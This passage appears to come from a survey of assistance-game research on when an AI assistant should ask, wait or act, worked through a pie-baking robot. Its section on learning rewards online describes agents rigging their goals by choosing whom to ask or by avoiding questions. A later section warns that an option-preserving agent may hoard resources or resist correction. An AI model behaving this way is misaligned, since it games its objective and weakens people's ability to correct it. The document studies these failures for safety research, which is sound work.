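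The guarantee holds only on average. On a day when Alice wants apple, a robot that blindly bakes apple scores 7.5, while the optimal one may score 6. The guarantee also depends on the robot's model of Alice. If the real Alice is never home before step 10, or praises any pie she is handed, a policy that is optimal for the modeled Alice can do worse than the simple rule of making the crust and waiting.

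The kitchen example is small enough that anyone can work out the best policy by hand. The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built for requests in ordinary language can look only a little way ahead. It estimates the value of asking and then acting, and the value of acting now and perhaps being corrected, and chooses the option with the higher estimate. Because its policy is only approximately optimal, it is no longer guaranteed to do at least as well as each of the three simple strategies.

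## When should the assistant ask before it does anything?

An assistant has the best reason to ask first when its first step depends on the answer. In the worked example, the robot that made the crust early did better only because it could make the crust while Alice was out. Suppose instead that she asks for "a pie" and might mean sweet or savoury. A sweet crust has sugar in it, so the robot can't mix the dough until it knows which she wants. A robot that does the shared steps before asking has none to do here, so it also asks straight away.

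The case for asking first is stronger when a mistake can't be undone. Suppose Alice tells the robot to clear out the fridge, and at the back it finds a jar of grey paste that could be rubbish or the sourdough starter she has fed for ten years. If the robot throws out the starter, no correction will bring it back. The case is also stronger if Alice is in the next room, because asking her takes almost no time.

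Asking gives a robot useful information only if the person's answer could change what the robot does. This is the only strict requirement for asking, because a robot can have good reasons to ask about a mistake it could fix, or to wait for someone who is out.

### Why uncertainty alone is not a reason to ask

A question has zero value under the formula for the value of information if the robot would bake the same pie after every answer, however uncertain the robot is. If apple is the best choice whatever Alice says, its expected scores under her possible answers average out to its expected score now, so asking doesn't raise the robot's expected score.

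An answer can teach the robot something and still be worth nothing if it doesn't change what the robot does. With the bag of apples on the counter, the robot gives apple a probability of 0.6. Suppose it asks whether Alice would like cinnamon. A yes would raise apple to 0.7 and a no would lower it to 0.45, with blueberry and cherry sharing the rest. The robot would bake apple after either answer.

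So a robot that tries to reduce its uncertainty has the wrong target. Suppose one of Alice's 64 cousins is coming to dinner, each equally likely, and the robot would bake the same pie for any of them. Asking which cousin is coming would remove 6 bits of entropy. Suppose also that the only flour in the house is almond flour, and there is a 2% chance that the guest has a nut allergy. Asking about the allergy would remove only 0.14 bits. But if a good pie scores 10, no pie scores 0 and an allergic reaction scores −100, baking without asking has an expected score of 9.8 − 2 = 7.8. Asking raises it to 9.8, because the robot would then bake only if the guest had no allergy. That gain of 2 is more than the 1.5 deducted for asking a question and using a step. A robot that picks questions by entropy would instead start by asking which cousin is coming, though the answer would not change what it bakes.

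Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) add permission to this principle in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of assistants that decide for themselves when to offer help. They say a question has no positive information value if the answer doesn't change the assistant's belief, what it has permission to do, or the value of its later actions. The robot may be 99% sure that Alice would let it spend £60 of her money on cherries and still have to ask, because in their model only consent that the system can verify counts as permission. They also note that a question can be worth asking out of politeness.

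An assistant that looks only one question ahead can miss questions worth asking. Suppose apple is three times as likely as cherry, and the robot can ask two questions, each of which could halve the odds in favor of apple. After one answer against apple, the odds are 3 to 2 and the robot still bakes apple, so each question has zero value by itself. After two such answers, the odds are 3 to 4 and it should bake cherry, so asking both questions has value. A robot that values questions one at a time would never ask either.

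### Doing nothing, asking or acting

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research system for scheduling meetings. LookOut had to choose whether to act on its own, start a dialogue with the user or leave the user alone. The analysis depends on *p*, the probability that the user has the goal the action would serve. Acting helps if the user has that goal and gets in the way if not. Each option's expected utility is an average of its utilities in those two cases, weighted by their probabilities, so it is a straight line in *p*.

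Suppose the robot overhears Alice telling someone that friends are coming to dinner. Perhaps she would like a pie. The scores here are invented.

| Option | Score if she wants a pie | Score if she doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask her | 7 | −1 | −1 + 8*p* |
| Bake the pie | 9 | −6 | −6 + 15*p* |

Baking scores best if she wants the pie, because she gets it sooner and nobody bothers her. It scores worst if she doesn't, because the robot has wasted the ingredients. To find where two lines cross, Tang and colleagues give a formula:

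*p* = (*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ) / (*d*ⱼ − *d*ᵢ)

where *u* is an option's score when *p* is zero and *d* is the slope of its line. Doing nothing and asking cross at 1/8, or 0.125. Asking and baking cross at 5/7, or about 0.71. So the robot should keep quiet below 12.5%, ask between 12.5% and 71%, and bake above that. Doing nothing and baking also cross, at 0.4, but asking scores 2.2 at that point and beats both, so that crossing has no effect on the choice.

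Now suppose the only fruit in the house is a bowl of quinces that Alice is saving for her mother's birthday, and using them up by mistake would be a loss of 40 instead of 6. The robot then has to be 95% sure before it bakes without asking.

The analysis also assumes that Alice answers promptly. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) points out that LookOut does not account for users who fail to reply in time, and that the choice is no longer so simple once waiting noticeably hurts the outcome. In the kitchen, each step of delay lowers the score by 0.5 if Alice wants the pie. If she takes *W* steps to answer, the score for asking becomes −1 + (8 − 0.5*W*)*p*. When *W* reaches 11, the asking line just touches the point where the other two lines cross, and for longer delays asking is never the best option, whatever the robot believes.

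*The Lumiere Project* (2013), about a 1990s Microsoft prototype for Excel, describes help that depended on a probability threshold set by the user. Tang and colleagues show that a single threshold on *p* may not be optimal when other things vary too, so a designer may not be able to calculate one cut-off and build it in. With the quinces, for example, the same belief calls for baking in one kitchen and asking in the other. They also point out that an assistant can keep quiet now and step in later. If Alice is likely to mention dessert in her next phone call, keeping quiet is worth more than the zero in the table.

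### Can a language model work out what a question is worth?

In the kitchen somebody has supplied all the numbers. An assistant that takes requests in ordinary language has to estimate them, and *Value of Information*, the source of the clarify-or-commit rule, tested whether language models can do that. The system works through these steps at each turn:

1. It asks the model for a probability for each thing the user might want.
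2. It has the model write a few questions with a limited set of answers.
3. For each question, it has the model predict the possible answers and re-estimate the probabilities after each one.
4. It works out how much each question would improve the best available action on average, then asks the best one if the gain exceeds a fixed cost, and otherwise acts.

Unlike the method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, this one makes no allowance for corrections, so it has more reason to ask.

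The researchers used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, language models from OpenAI and Google, on four tasks. The first was 20 Questions with 100 possible animals, where a correct guess earned 1. The second was the same game with 15 diseases and real conversations between doctors and patients, where a correct diagnosis earned 10. In the third, the system saw five of a traveller's earlier flight choices and predicted which of three flights they would choose. In the fourth, it shopped online from requests that left out details such as size or colour.

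They compared it with four alternatives: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it was unsure, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a set level. For each alternative with a setting to tune, they searched for the best value. They report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

One example shows why stakes matter as well as confidence. An agent that asked questions until it was 90% confident needed 17 to identify an alpaca, though it already had the right animal after eight. In a diagnosis game, it reached 90% after nine questions and was wrong. The value-based method stopped earlier with the animal, but asked 13 questions in the diagnosis game and got the right diagnosis.

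The combined results for animals and diseases with Gemini are more mixed than the headline:

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best rival | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | Asked until 90% confident |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | Asked 5 questions |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | Asked until 50% confident |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | Never asked |

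The method's largest lead was 1.36, at a penalty of 0.05 per question, and it lost at both higher penalties. An appendix table for the same model and games gives a lead of only 0.26 at the 0.05 penalty. With GPT-4.1 at the lowest penalty, always asking 20 questions scored 14.40, the method scored 14.14, and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. In the flight task, GPT-4.1 did as well with about 1.5 questions as with a fixed four. In the shopping task, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, never asking scored 0.54 and the method scored 0.52.

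The animal game also shows that an agent that looks only one question ahead can miss questions worth asking. With 100 equally likely animals, a guess has a 1% chance of being right. The best yes-or-no question halves the list and raises that chance to 2%, which adds 0.01 to the expected reward, less than the 0.05 penalty for asking. An agent that did this calculation exactly would ask nothing, even though seven good questions would identify the animal and earn a reward of 1 for a total penalty of 0.35.

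The agent with real language models did play the game, because it overestimated the value of asking. In the alpaca game, it put that value at 0.26 at the first question. This helped it by keeping it asking long enough to reach the useful questions. It may also explain why the agent lost when the penalty for each question was high, since it kept asking questions whose answers weren't worth the penalty. The models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases. The researchers set the penalty themselves, so the experiments don't show how much questions bother real people.

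### Do people ask when an answer is worth most?

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, tested whether people follow the same logic. They expected uncertainty to matter most when acting without the answer could lead to a much worse result. They measured this with *expected regret*, the average loss from taking the best available action now instead of choosing with full information. It equals the value of a question whose answer would remove all uncertainty.

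In the first experiment, a customer asks a bartender what drinks there are. The bartender doesn't know whether the customer wants a cocktail or a soft drink, and can name only the cocktails, name only the soft drinks, list everything, or ask. The right short answer is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Listing everything always serves the customer but takes effort, so it is worth 1 − δ. If ε is the probability that the customer wants the less likely kind of drink, the best short answer has an expected regret of ε and the full list has a regret of δ. The bartender chooses the better of these, so the remaining regret is the smaller of ε and δ.

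When the researchers fitted the model to people's choices, δ was about 0.11 for a menu of four drinks and 0.32 for a menu of eight. ε was about 0.17 when the customer had a likely preference and 0.49 when both kinds were equally likely. On the short menu the regret is 0.11 in both cases, because the bartender can list everything. On the long menu it rises from 0.17 to 0.32 when the bartender is unsure, which produces the interaction. The model turns these average regrets into a probability of asking of about 44% on the short menu, and on the long menu about 49% when the customer has a likely preference and 62% when the bartender is unsure.

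The 125 participants behaved much as predicted. With the long menu, they asked more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted (estimated effect 1.58, 95% credible interval 0.75 to 2.48). With the short menu, there was no clear difference in how often they asked, and they tended to list everything when unsure. The model did not predict that people would favour the kind of drink the story had mentioned last when both kinds were equally likely.

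The second experiment, with 120 participants, was about instructions. A friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. In a version where a mistake would do more damage, the participant might break down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each action.

Having more than one option raised the rating for asking a clarifying question by about 20 points, but three options didn't raise it more than two. The rating was about 4.5 points higher when a mistake would be serious. The interaction between uncertainty and the seriousness of a mistake is much harder to see here. Uncertainty raised the rating by 21.2 points when a mistake would be serious and 18.6 when it would be minor, and the credible intervals overlap almost entirely. The researchers read both experiments as support for their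 prediction, but the second mostly shows two separate effects. A robot that copied these answers would stop to ask which cabinet holds the pots when it could open both in a couple of seconds.

One reason may be that asking had almost no downside. The researchers did not vary this, and they note that in real life a question takes time and can make the person asking look incompetent to a superior.

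### Asking for help when a mistake is permanent

These methods all need some estimate of what could go wrong. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, consider an agent that starts without one. It knows nothing about its surroundings, nobody will ever reset it, and some mistakes are permanent. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. If it learns by trying actions, its first try may leave it permanently with low reward.

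So the researchers add a mentor, whom the agent can ask at any step to show what they would do in that situation. The agent keeps a record of the situations it has asked about and what the mentor did. At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action, and the agent looks for the most similar situation in its record where the mentor took that action. If the two situations differ by less than a set distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and copies them. It also asks at random now and then, so that the learning algorithm keeps improving.

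The agent therefore asks because a situation is unfamiliar, without estimating how useful the answer would be. Some of its questions will be unnecessary, but it has no safe way to tell which ones in advance.

The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor. The researchers assume that what is safe in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, where *L* is how quickly safety can fall off as situations differ. A wrong action in a familiar situation then adds at most *L* × ε to the risk of disaster. If the learning algorithm makes *R* wrong proposals, the total added risk is at most *L* × ε × *R*. The agent uses a smaller ε when it has more steps ahead, which is enough to push this total towards zero.

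A disaster could make the agent lose all its future reward, but because the risk shrinks, its average loss per step compared with the mentor also goes to zero. The share of steps on which it asks goes to zero too. The researchers believe this is the first such guarantee for an agent that faces permanent mistakes and infinitely many possible situations.

An assistant can take a very long time to become self-sufficient. Over *T* steps, the number of questions grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, leaving out constant factors, that is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and more than 500,000 with ten, which is far fewer dimensions than a household robot would need.

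The proof also assumes that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which the researchers call a major open problem. In their example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a good description has to treat them as different. Similarly, a robot that has learned to throw out old jars of jam is safe with the jar in Alice's fridge only if it can tell that grey paste is something else. The proof also requires that the agent sees everything relevant about its situation, that it knows a family of policies that includes the mentor's, and that the mentor always answers. The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

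### What if the assistant can influence the answer?

All of this assumes that the answer is evidence about something that was already true. The main objection to asking is that this assumption may be wrong. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who can't decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent, and whatever that parent says becomes the child's goal. Banking is easier to score well at, so a child with the banker's goal gets 10 and a child with the doctor's goal gets 1.

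Suppose the child already knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child wants the highest score, the child asks the mother. The child learns nothing from her answer, and has chosen a goal by choosing whom to ask.

If asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But asking the father would score higher under either goal, with 10 instead of 9 under the banker's goal and 1 instead of 0 under the doctor's. The child gives up a certain point to end up with an easier goal.

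Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that a learning process should have. It is *uninfluenceable* if the answers only reveal facts that the agent can't change. This would be true if the parents always agreed, because then asking either one would show which career was right. It is *unriggable*, a weaker property, if the agent's choices can't change the average of the goals it expects to end up with. For example, an agent will play chess as white or black depending on a coin toss, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will swap because it is much easier to lose at chess than to win.

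In theory, an assistance game avoids this. Alice's preferences are fixed before play begins, and the robot updates its belief about them by Bayes' rule. Its belief before a question therefore equals the average of its possible beliefs afterward, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is. This means it can't expect a question to shift its belief toward apple. In the cinnamon example, the robot expects a yes 60% of the time. Its belief would be 0.7 after a yes and 0.45 after a no, and 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.6, the belief it started with.

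That protection disappears if a designer tells the robot that the right pie is whichever one Alice names. When Alice is tired, she often accepts the first option she hears. A robot that scores more for pies that are quick to make could then raise its score by offering her the quickest one first.

Armstrong and colleagues showed several of these problems in a small simulated grid. The agent loses 0.1 for every move. A pile of money is worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor. The father stands one square away, and the mother stands two squares away in the other direction. The researchers treat the mother's opinion as correct.

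| What the agent knows at the start | What it does when its goal is whatever it hears | Its true score | Score with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother would say banker and the father would say doctor | Walks to the mother, hears "banker", then walks back for the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Asks the father, because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

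In the first row, the agent asks a pointless question. It can already predict the mother's answer, but that answer counts only once the agent has heard it. In the second row, the agent does the reverse and makes sure nobody tells it the answer, because as long as it doesn't ask, it counts the money as half right and its expected score is 4.9.

Their remedy is to define the goal by what the answer would have been if the agent had followed a fixed default. In their example, if the agent's goal is whatever somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now, the agent can write the message itself. If its goal is whatever that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own message gains it nothing. In the grid, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so the agent's goal became whatever she would have said if it had done so. The agent could then act on what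 it already knew and ask only when it didn't know.

Someone still has to choose the default. The researchers chose to count the mother as correct in the grid, and much of the gap in the last row comes from that choice. They also acknowledge that a learning process that people can change while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance. Alice's robot could aim for the pie she would have named if nobody had suggested one. It would then gain nothing from asking a leading question, but it would also have to ignore her if she smelled the neighbour's cherry pie at five o'clock and changed her mind.

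## Which steps can be taken safely before the objective is known?

While Alice is at the office, the robot can make a crust because every pie needs one. It is harder to judge whether the robot should turn on the oven, rinse the blueberries or clear the counter. One of these steps might be right whatever she wants, another might do little harm if wrong, and a third might be worth the risk. A robot that applies one of these three standards will sometimes refuse a step that another would allow.

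### Three definitions of a robust step

For each candidate reward θ, suppose the robot knew that θ was true. Let *V*(*s*; θ) be the best total reward it could then get from state *s*, and let *Q*(*s*, *a*; θ) be the best it could get if it took action *a* first. The loss from *a* under θ is *V*(*s*; θ) − *Q*(*s*, *a*; θ). A step can be reward-robust in three senses:

- **Strict:** the loss is zero under every candidate, so the step begins an optimal plan whatever Alice wants.
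- **Tolerant:** the loss is no more than a small amount ε under any candidate.
- **Average:** the step has a higher expected value under the robot's belief than leaving it until later.

Suppose the robot can make the crust or set the oven to 200 °C. Apple and blueberry pies bake at that temperature, but a cherry pie needs a cooler oven, and letting the oven cool carries a penalty of 0.1. The robot gives each filling a probability of 32%, and there is a 4% chance that Alice wants no pie. If she wants none, the penalty is 0.1 for having heated the oven or, as before, 3 for having made the crust.

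| Step | Loss if apple | Loss if blueberry | Loss if cherry | Loss if no pie | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the crust | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.12 |
| Set the oven to 200 °C | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.036 |

The oven fails the strict test because of the cherry pie, and the crust fails it because of "no pie". If ε is 0.2, the oven passes the tolerant test but the crust fails it. The crust easily passes the average test because it saves 1.5 in delay 96% of the time, an average saving of 1.44.

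The average test can allow a step that is very bad under an unlikely candidate. For example, a step that gains 1 with probability 98% and loses 40 with probability 2% passes because its average gain is 0.18. The tolerant test would block this step, but it would also block a step because of a one-in-a-million candidate.

The problem with the strict test is that it doesn't account for the robot's uncertainty. We saw that a robot should ask Alice before she goes out, even though making the crust begins an optimal plan for every pie. The strict test can also rule out a good place to wait. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* gives the example of an Uber driver who has no customer yet. Suppose the next customer will be at the station or the airport, which are 16 minutes apart, and will give up after waiting 10 minutes. A driver who doesn't know which should wait halfway, but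 the strict test rules this out if the fastest route to each place doesn't pass through the halfway point.

### Finding the commitment point

The robot can find the commitment point by comparing the candidates' plans one step at a time:

1. For each candidate, list every action that could begin an optimal plan from the current state.
2. Keep the actions that are on all the lists.
3. If any are left, take one and repeat from the new state. If none are left, this is the commitment point.

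| Step | Best actions for apple | Best actions for blueberry | Best actions for cherry | On every list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mix dough, slice apples | Mix dough, rinse blueberries | Mix dough, pit cherries | Mix dough |
| 2 | Roll dough, slice apples | Roll dough, rinse blueberries | Roll dough, pit cherries | Roll dough |
| 3 | Line the dish, slice apples | Line the dish, rinse blueberries | Line the dish, pit cherries | Line the dish |
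| 4 | Slice apples | Rinse blueberries | Pit cherries | None |

The lists must include every optimal first action because some jobs can be done in any order. If the robot wrote down only one plan per pie, the apple plan might start with slicing apples and the cherry plan with pitting cherries. The robot would then stop at step 1 and never make the crust.

A tolerant robot can keep every action whose loss is at most ε, and it will get further before it has to stop. But small losses add up. Ten steps that each lose 0.2 lose 2 in total, so the robot needs a limit for the whole plan as well as for each step.

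Doing nothing has to pass the same test. If there are no cherries in the house and the shop closes at five, a robot that waits past five can no longer make cherry pie. The commitment point is then closing time, even if the crust isn't finished.

Evidence can also move the commitment point later. If cherry pies need a lattice top and the others need a plain lid, the plans diverge when the robot rolls out the top. But if Alice sends a message saying "not cherry", the robot can also make the plain lid before it knows which of the other pies she wants.

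This method requires the robot to solve one planning problem per candidate. That is easy with three pies, but the Minecraft assistant described earlier could compare only a sample of the possible houses, and the sample might leave out the one house whose plan differs from the others at the first brick.

### Planning for an answer that arrives later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* gives the assistant a single quantity to maximise instead of having it compare plans. It describes a *delayed specification assistance game*, in which the assistant can see everything about the world except the reward function, and reward depends only on the state. The person does nothing until a random time *t*, then communicates the whole reward function at once. The assistant can't affect when *t* comes and learns nothing about the reward before then.

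Once the answer arrives, the assistant simply follows the best plan for the reward it has heard. What remains is to choose a *prefix policy*, the policy it follows until then. For a given true reward function *R*, the total reward is

Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ⁻¹ γⁱ *R*(*s*ᵢ) + γᵗ *V*(*s*ₜ; *R*)

The assistant doesn't know *R*, so it averages this over its belief. Before time *t* it behaves the same way whatever *R* is, so it can replace *R*(*s*ᵢ) with the average reward of that state, *R̄*(*s*ᵢ). After time *t* it will have a different plan for each *R*, so it has to work out the best result under each reward function and then average the results. The best prefix policy maximises

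E[ Σᵢ₌₀ᵗ⁻¹ γⁱ *R̄*(*s*ᵢ) + γᵗ · average over *R* of *V*(*s*ₜ; *R*) ]

The sum is the reward the assistant expects to collect while it waits. The last term is its ability to do well after the answer comes, under whichever reward turns out to be true. In the kitchen, if we ignore delay and there is only enough flour for one pie, the finished crust has an average ability of 10 because the robot can turn it into any of the three pies. A finished apple pie has an average ability of 3.33.

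The paper expresses this ability as a quantity called POWER, defined as (1 − γ)/γ times the average of *V*(*s*; *R*) − *R*(*s*). Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the current step's reward, which the assistant can no longer change. The assistant should care only about POWER if every state has the same average reward, and only about average reward if every state has the same POWER.

The problem becomes much easier if the answer has the same probability *p* of arriving at each step. The best prefix policy is then the best policy for an ordinary Markov decision process with this reward:

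*R*′(*s*) = (1 − *p*) *R̄*(*s*) + *p* · average over *R* of *V*(*s*; *R*)

and a discount factor of (1 − *p*)γ. Nothing in this new problem is hidden, so standard methods can solve it efficiently. If a designer knows only the average wait, the paper recommends setting *p* to 1 divided by that wait, because this assumes the least about when the answer will come.

Suppose the crust is ready, there is no flour for another, and the right pie earns 1 for each step it is on the table, with γ = 0.9. The right pie is then worth 10. Finishing it takes a step, so the crust is worth 9 once Alice answers, and its *R*′ is 9*p*. An apple pie is right one time in three, so its *R*′ is (1 − *p*)/3 + 3.33*p*. The crust is better if *p* is above 1/18, so the robot should stop at the crust if it expects an answer within 18 steps on average, and otherwise bake an apple pie. If it has seen the bag of apples and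 gives apple a probability of 60%, the limit on the expected wait falls to 6 steps.

### What the gridworld experiments found

The researchers used this objective to grade an existing method, *attainable utility preservation*, rather than to train a new agent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) explains the idea behind the method. Correcting a robot's reward function after a mistake is futile if the robot has already broken the equipment it needs. So the agent gets its usual reward minus a penalty for changing, compared with doing nothing, its ability to pursue a set of other goals, which can be random. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many random goals also stays able to pursue the right one.

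The tests used two small grids where an agent earns 1 whenever it is on a goal square. In the Options grid, the quickest route pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays permanently. In the Damage grid, a person paces back and forth in the way. Each agent followed its policy for 10 steps. The researchers then scored it under a different reward function, adding the reward from those steps to the most it could still earn from where it ended up. Neither agent saw the reward functions used for scoring.

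| Reward function used for grading | Options: average lead of the cautious agent | Damage: average lead of the cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random reward functions | 15.59 (ahead on 78%) | 1.22 (ahead on 49%) |
| Reach the goal, with a penalty for the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite of that | −2 | −20 |

The cautious agent does very well when the side effect matters, as expected, since Turner and his co-authors designed the method to pass these tests. The agent also lost little when the grader rewarded the side effect, as the last row shows, which is a more interesting result. With random rewards, the cautious agent had a clear lead in Options but did no better than chance in Damage, and the researchers did not know why. One plausible reason is that pushing a crate into a corner rules out many future states, while bumping into somebody rules out few. These results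 support the objective as a way to measure side effects. They don't show that a robot could use it in a real kitchen, where nobody can list the possible reward functions or calculate the best result under each.

More worryingly, the objective rewards the assistant for keeping its options open, and the paper warns that such an agent may prevent people from correcting it. A robot rewarded for being able to bake anything, for example, could hoard all the flour in the house. The model assumes that the assistant has no effect on when the answer arrives, so it cannot represent a robot that hides Alice's phone to delay her answer.

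### Keeping the person's options open

An assistant could try to preserve Alice's options instead of its own. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, add a bonus to the assistant's reward for the person's *empowerment*. This is a measure of how much the person's actions can affect what happens next:

Empowerment(*s*) = max I(*A*; *S*_T | *s*)

Here *A* is a sequence of the person's actions, *S*_T is the state *T* steps later, I is the mutual information between them, and the maximum is over ways of choosing the actions. If the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. In the paper's example, a robot controls four doors. One is too small for the person and two lead to the same place, so the robot opens one of those two and the fourth door. It doesn't need a list of the person's possible goals or a belief about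 them.

They tested this in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person and the assistant can move the blocks. They compared this assistant with one that watches the person and infers which of the possible goals is theirs, where the possible goals are either two candidates or every square in the grid. Each entry gives the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal within 1,000 steps, then the average number of steps in the successful trials.

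| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, without the true one | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.3 steps |
| Infers the goal from every square | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Increases empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.8 steps |

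The empowerment assistant ignores the goal, which makes the person slower. When the right goal is on a short list, the person takes about 20% longer to get out of the corner with this assistant, and nearly twice as long to reach the goal from the centre. The other assistants' averages leave out failed trials, which were half of the trials in one case, so they look better than they should.

The failures happened when the assistant pushed a block onto the goal by mistake. The simulated person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so neither of them moved again. One question would have ended this standoff, but the assistant couldn't ask questions. An assistant that switched to increasing empowerment at that point would have moved the block away, so Du and colleagues suggest a combined method.

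They also tried the idea with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but couldn't see the flags. Calculating true empowerment was too slow, so the researchers simulated 10 random flights from each position and used the spread of their endpoints as a bonus for the copilot. Players landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that received the bonus. The copilot learned to slow and steady the craft, which helps wherever the player wants to land, but players' comments suggest that they lost some left and right control.

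Making the crust can increase or reduce Alice's empowerment, depending on *T*. It uses flour that she could have used for bread or pancakes. If *T* is half an hour, the crust still increases her options, because it brings three pies within reach. If *T* is a whole day, it probably reduces them, and the robot would do better to clear the counter. Empowerment also counts every reachable state equally, including ones nobody would want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) addresses this with a method that learns from the person's actions which states they may be trying to reach. The method is also easier to scale up, and its tests included Overcooked, a two-player cooking game.

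### Planning for the worst of several rewards

An assistant can also choose early steps by imagining that the true reward is one of the less favourable candidates. Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, built an agent that works this way without being told which actions are safe. They trained 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards from the same familiar examples. The networks agree about situations like those in training and often disagree about new ones, so each network works as a sample from the agent's belief. The agent then repeats these steps:

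1. Draw *N* of the networks at random.
2. Find the *k* networks under which its current policy scores worst.
3. Adjust the policy to do better under the average of those *k*.

The agent plans for nearly the worst case when *k* = 1 and *N* = 20, and for the average when *k* = *N*.

In their simplest test, the agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it. An eleventh action, called asking for help, always earns 0.25. After training, they showed it pictures of clothing. A network that picked the action with the highest predicted reward asked for help less than 2% of the time. The 1-of-20 agent asked 89% of the time when it planned for each picture separately, but only 29% of the time when it planned for all the pictures together. The rate was lower because a reward function that was bad for one picture might be fine for the others.

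The last test was a driving game in which the car earned 1 point for each space it moved forward and lost points equal to twice its speed when it hit an obstacle. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. When the researchers put them on the road, agents that planned for the average kept driving at almost full speed, while the cautious agents slowed down and hit fewer obstacles. A car that slows from 3 spaces per step to 1 gives up 2 points per step, even when there is nothing to hit.

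Caution also lowers scores in familiar situations. When planning for each picture separately, the 1-of-20 agent named 96.9% of ordinary digits correctly and asked for help with 2.8%. The agent that planned for the average named 99.4% correctly and almost never asked for help. The 1-of-20 agent's expected score was therefore about 0.976, compared with 0.994. In a harder version, with larger penalties for mistakes and help only sometimes available, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 84.1% when help was available. It is harder to say how much the agent gained with the clothing, because the researchers didn't define a correct reward there and judged its behaviour by whether it looked cautious.

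In the kitchen, the result depends on how many rewards the robot samples. Suppose there is a 4% chance that Alice wants no pie. The worst of *N* samples will be "no pie" with probability 1 − 0.96ᴺ, and a robot with *k* = 1 behaves as if that were the real probability. We saw that the crust is worth making only while this probability is below one third. The robot therefore makes the crust if it samples nine or fewer rewards, but not if it samples ten or more. With 20 samples, it gives up 1.32 in expected reward to guard against that 4% chance.

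### What if the true goal is missing from the list?

A step can look neutral only because the list of candidate objectives is too short. Freedman, Levine and colleagues point out in *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration* that boiling water helps somebody who is making spaghetti but not somebody who is making a blueberry pie. A wheat crust begins an optimal plan for all three of Alice's pies, so it passes the strict test. But if one of her guests can't eat wheat, it is the wrong first step for every dessert she could serve, and comparing the three pies would not reveal this. In the grid example with the trapped person, success from the centre fell from 100% to 55% when the true goal was not one of the two candidates.

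Sampling many rewards doesn't necessarily help. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained their networks on only 1% of the digits, planning for the worst case no longer made the agent more cautious. The networks had too few examples to learn that asking for help always gave the same small reward.

One repair is to reserve some probability for "something else" and estimate how bad each step would be in that case. The robot can tell that using all the flour would be worse than using half, even without knowing what the something else is. Another repair is to check each step against goals that have nothing to do with pies, as Turner's method does with random goals. The Options grid suggests this can work, but the Damage grid suggests random goals may miss things people care about. The robot could also ask one broad question, such as whether there is anything the guests can't eat, and leave the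 filling until later.

### What does preparation use up?

Preparation uses ingredients, makes a mess and gives the robot chances to break things. Freedman and colleagues measure a robot's *helpfulness* as the cost of the task when the person works alone minus the cost when they work together. For example, a person makes a blueberry pie in 9 steps alone and in 6 with a robot, so the robot's helpfulness is 3. A robot that keeps dropping flour and pie plates can have negative helpfulness even if every step it attempts is part of the right plan.

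The robot should therefore include the chance of an accident in the expected value of each step, and also what the step takes away from other goals. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* gives a formula for the second part. If the answer has probability *p* of arriving at each step, the assistant can use the average reward minus this penalty:
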